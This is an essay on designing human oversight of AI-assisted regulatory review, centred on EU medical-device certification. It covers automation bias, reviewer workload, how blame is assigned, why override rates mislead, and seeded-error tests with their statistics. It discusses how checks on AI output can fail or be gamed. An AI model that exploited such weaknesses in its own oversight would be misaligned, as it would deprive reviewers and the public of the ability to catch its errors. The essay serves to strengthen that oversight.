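Better displays can make reviewers overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked an AI agent's work with an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Someone also has to decide which material gets the closest review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The EDPS recommends more scrutiny where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. But software can report high confidence and still be wrong about a design unlike any in its training data, so a person should review novel features and anything whose failure could kill someone, whatever the software's confidence level.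 A person should also review some randomly chosen material. Otherwise applicants may learn which sections nobody reads and put their worst test results there.

A second person who did not do the assessment can catch what the first one missed, and Annex VII already requires this separation for medical devices. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can work in parallel without knowing each other's conclusions. Sequential review takes less work because the second reviewer can concentrate on weak points, but that reviewer may defer to a colleague just as people defer to machines. Parallel review takes nearly twice as much work and needs a rule for settling disagreements. Both methods lose most of their value if the two people work from the same AI summary.

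Reviewers must also be able to stop an approval without being penalized. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, also includes the power to halt the entire system when someone suspects a wider fault. With these powers, people will sometimes delay a good product.

Targets and paperwork can discourage reviewers from objecting, even when no one is punished for it. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme could in theory overrule its debt notices, but the EDPS reports that their targets rewarded the volume of notices over accuracy. If a refusal takes a two-page memo and an approval takes one click, tired reviewers will approve more. Asking for a short reason in both cases would add a few minutes to each.

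Airport security offers a precedent for limiting reviewers' workload. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a University of Basel thesis, the EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

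Reading a fatigue report is very different from screening baggage, so approvers shouldn't copy the 20-minute limit, but they could still cap each reviewer's workload. The EDPS suggests a workload quota for each shift and no other duties during oversight. For approvals, a limit on pages makes more sense than a limit on files, because one file may have 20 pages and the next 3,000. Any limit that reduces reviewers' workload means hiring more reviewers or approving fewer products.

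The records should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the review. They need to include the AI's version, its instructions and original output, the reviewer's initial view, the pages they opened, and what they changed and why. The US transportation department's seven-day deletion rule makes this harder unless staff save the exchange as an official record. But logging which pages reviewers open also records how they work, which they may resent or learn to get around by scrolling without reading.

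### When the person who signs takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents involving complex automated systems and how the media covered them. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame and so protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Robert, who signed 40 device certificates in an hour, could easily end up in this position. If one of the devices injures patients, investigators will find his name on the certificate. They may never learn who chose the AI, or who decided that one manager could handle 40 files an hour. The notified body can then discipline Robert and keep the same tool and workload.

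Requiring sign-off from someone with no power over a decision may not make them careful. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those with one.

Responsibility should match authority. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Whoever chose the AI should therefore answer for its measured error rate, and whoever set the workload should answer for the hours available. The reviewer should answer for how they judged the evidence they had the time and power to examine. A reviewer who read 300 pages of a 2,000-page file should be able to sign for those 300 and state that the AI checked the rest.

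This rule does not excuse everyone who signs. Signe had a free week and never opened the file on the fuel valve. If the file was available to her, she shares the responsibility for missing the failed test. Sterz and colleagues also caution against using their definition as a template for legal liability, which varies between countries and fields of law.

### Standards in draft

European standards bodies are drafting a standard to support the AI Act's rules on human oversight. The German edition is *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards institute, DIN. Its table of contents lists testing for automation bias, dealing with overload, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It lists a section on reviewers' independence only under remote biometric identification. DIN set a deadline of 7 October 2026 for public comments, so the text may still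 change.

A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. The European standard will not bind a notified body whose assessment tool is not high-risk, but the body can still use the standard's tests.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Nobody yet knows how many more defects a certification engineer would catch after adopting any of the seven measures, so each approver has to measure this itself.

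### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors they catch. A 1% rate over 1,000 cases means that reviewers rejected ten recommendations. If the AI made ten errors, they may have caught them all. If it made 100, they missed at least 90, and possibly all 100, since the ten recommendations they rejected may have been correct.

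The rate is informative only when compared with the AI's true error rate, which someone has to measure separately. An approver could ask experts to reassess a random sample of files from the original evidence, without showing them the AI's result or the reviewer's. This is worth doing, but serious misses are rare, so the sample has to be large. In the earlier example, about one in every 380 applications the AI passed was defective. The experts would have to reassess nearly 23,000 of those applications to find 60 misses.

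### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded-error test places known errors among a reviewer's cases and counts how many the reviewer catches, which avoids waiting for real errors to occur. Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported on the FAA's introduction of the method. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar test for American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they do not.

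In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these projected images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more of the fake threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, so the fake threats are a useful measure of screeners' performance.

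Projected images also overstated the screeners' performance, since screeners detected 79% of the real items but a higher share of the projected ones. Some projected images look artificial, and the airport's screeners may have learned to recognise ones they had seen before. Pistillo and colleagues add that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. An approver should therefore treat a seeded-error score as a probable upper limit on what its reviewers catch in ordinary work.

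To test the review of a certification file, the approver could take an old application, verify the correct answer, and change one thing. For example, the approver could add a page reporting that a valve sticks at minus 40 degrees, then give the reviewer an AI summary that omits it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a similar procedure for scientific work. It also compares people who receive neutral instructions with people told to look for errors, and records how long they take and what they can access. A reviewer who finds the stuck valve only when told to look for errors has the skill but may not use it in routine reviews.

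Some test files should contain no planted error, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score. Planted errors also must not reach a real decision. At the airport, the software reveals that a gun is fake as soon as the screener reports it, and the screener then inspects the image again without it.

The choice of defects in a test matters as much as their number. Petra caught 90% of all serious defects but missed 35 of the 50 that the AI missed, so a test with ordinary defects would make her look excellent. Ghanem proposes a ratio that exposes this problem. An approver could adapt it by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on defects the AI missed by their miss rate on independently planted defects. Petra's ratio would be 70% divided by 10%, or 7. Jonas missed 30% of both, so his ratio would be 1, which means that his mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. To calculate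 the ratio, the approver needs defects that the AI has actually missed, for example faults in old applications that were found later.

### What 60 planted defects can show

Suppose an approver plants 60 defects and its reviewers catch them all. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%. With a 5% chance of missing each defect, they would catch all 60 about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). A much higher miss rate would make a perfect score very unlikely. When a test finds no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 planted defects with no misses.

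Suppose the reviewers miss 12 of the 60 defects. The best estimate of their miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 32%. The approver can rule out a miss rate of 5%, but can't tell whether its reviewers miss one defect in nine or nearly one in three. If it retrains them and they miss nine of the next 60, the improvement could easily be luck.

These calculations assume that each defect is an independent trial. The approver learns less from ten defects in one file than from ten in different files, because a reviewer having a bad day may miss every defect in a single file.

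An engineer who completes one file a week, with a planted defect in every fifth file, would need almost six years to reach 60 defects. Twelve engineers could reach 60 in about six months with five defects each, but the result would describe the group. The airport needed about 100 images per screener for even a rough comparison between individuals, and more for decisions with consequences for them. Missing two defects out of five is mostly a matter of chance, so it is a poor basis for an approver to discipline someone.

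### One hour, 30 pages

Reading a 2,000-page file at two minutes a page takes about 67 hours. A reviewer with one hour can read 30 pages, or 1.5% of the file. If only one page reveals the defect and the reviewer chooses pages at random, the chance of reading that page is also 1.5%.

A one-hour review can still be useful if someone plans it as a sample. The reviewer might read 20 pages on the most dangerous hazards and ten chosen at random from the rest. The record should then state that one person read those 30 pages, not that the file had a full human review. Even if all 30 pages were chosen at random and had no problems, they would be weak evidence about the whole file, because by the same shortcut as before, up to about one page in ten could still have a problem.

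### A specimen procedure for a medical device

Suppose Halden applies for an EU certificate for a second implanted insulin pump, with a 2,000-page file. The table shows which steps Annex VII of the device regulation requires and which are only good practice.

| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The notified body names the individual responsible for the procedure and assigns qualified assessors | Required (section 4.4) |
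| 2 | The assessors list the questions on which approval depends, before opening the AI's report | Good practice |
| 3 | They examine the laboratory tests, clinical evidence and risk analysis | Required (4.5) |
| 4 | Between them they read all 2,000 pages and record their answers, then compare these with the AI's and investigate every difference | Good practice |
| 5 | They write a report with a recommendation, which the responsible member of staff signs | Required (4.6) |
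| 6 | Staff who did not do the assessment verify that the documents are sufficient and no non-conformity is unresolved | Required (4.7) |
| 7 | These staff also read a planned sample of the original pages without the AI's summary | Good practice |
| 8 | Authorised staff who did not do the assessment decide, and the notified body documents their signed approval | Required (4.7 and 4.8) |
| 9 | The file shows who read which pages and preserves the AI's version, instructions and output | Good practice |
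| 10 | The notified body regularly tests its reviewers with altered copies of old files | Good practice |

A notified body could skip all five good-practice steps and still have a document for every required step. Step 4 takes the longest, at 67 hours, which is about nine working days for one assessor or three days each for a team of three. That fits within the 90 days the new EU timetable allows for verifying the product. A final reviewer could read 300 pages in ten hours.

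At two minutes a page, an airliner's file of 300,000 pages would take 10,000 hours to read, so even the assessors would have to work from a sample. The authority should record how it chose the sample, particularly if AI helped to choose it.

### Does this cancel the time saved?

Approvers buy AI to save time, but for Halden's pump, this procedure largely cancels that saving. The assessors read as much as they would without the AI, although it can still save hours on cross-checking and drafting. The notified body gains a second check that may find defects its staff would miss.

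Skipping the reading would save more time but could let more errors through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial drafts, some with one planted error. The reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the source data, and all of them when it could look up nine. The results don't directly apply to human reviewers, but they show how leaving a draft unchecked can seem to save time if nobody counts the mistakes.

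It is better to scale the review to the risk, as the EDPS recommends. Ghanem suggests five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to give software: how serious the consequences are, whether they can be reversed, how urgent the decision is, how easily the result can be verified, and whether anyone has a reason to deceive the system. Approving an implant would therefore need closer review than approving a drone flight over farmland, because a faulty implant is hard to replace and its manufacturer may be tempted to hide a bad test result, while an authority can cancel the flight in minutes.

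Suppose an approver receives 100 applications a year, each with 2,000 pages. Reading everything would take about 6,700 hours. If its staff read the ten most novel or hazardous applications in full and spent ten hours on each of the other 90, they would need about 1,570 hours, less than a quarter of that. The approver would save less if its staff had never read whole files. It could also reduce its reading only as far as the law allows.

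The approver should also use the results of the planted-error test to decide where to assign those hours. If a ten-hour review catches almost none of the errors, the approver should redesign it or, where the law permits, drop it and stop telling the public that a person checks these files. For Halden's pump, the law requires people to assess and decide, so the notified body would have to redesign the review.
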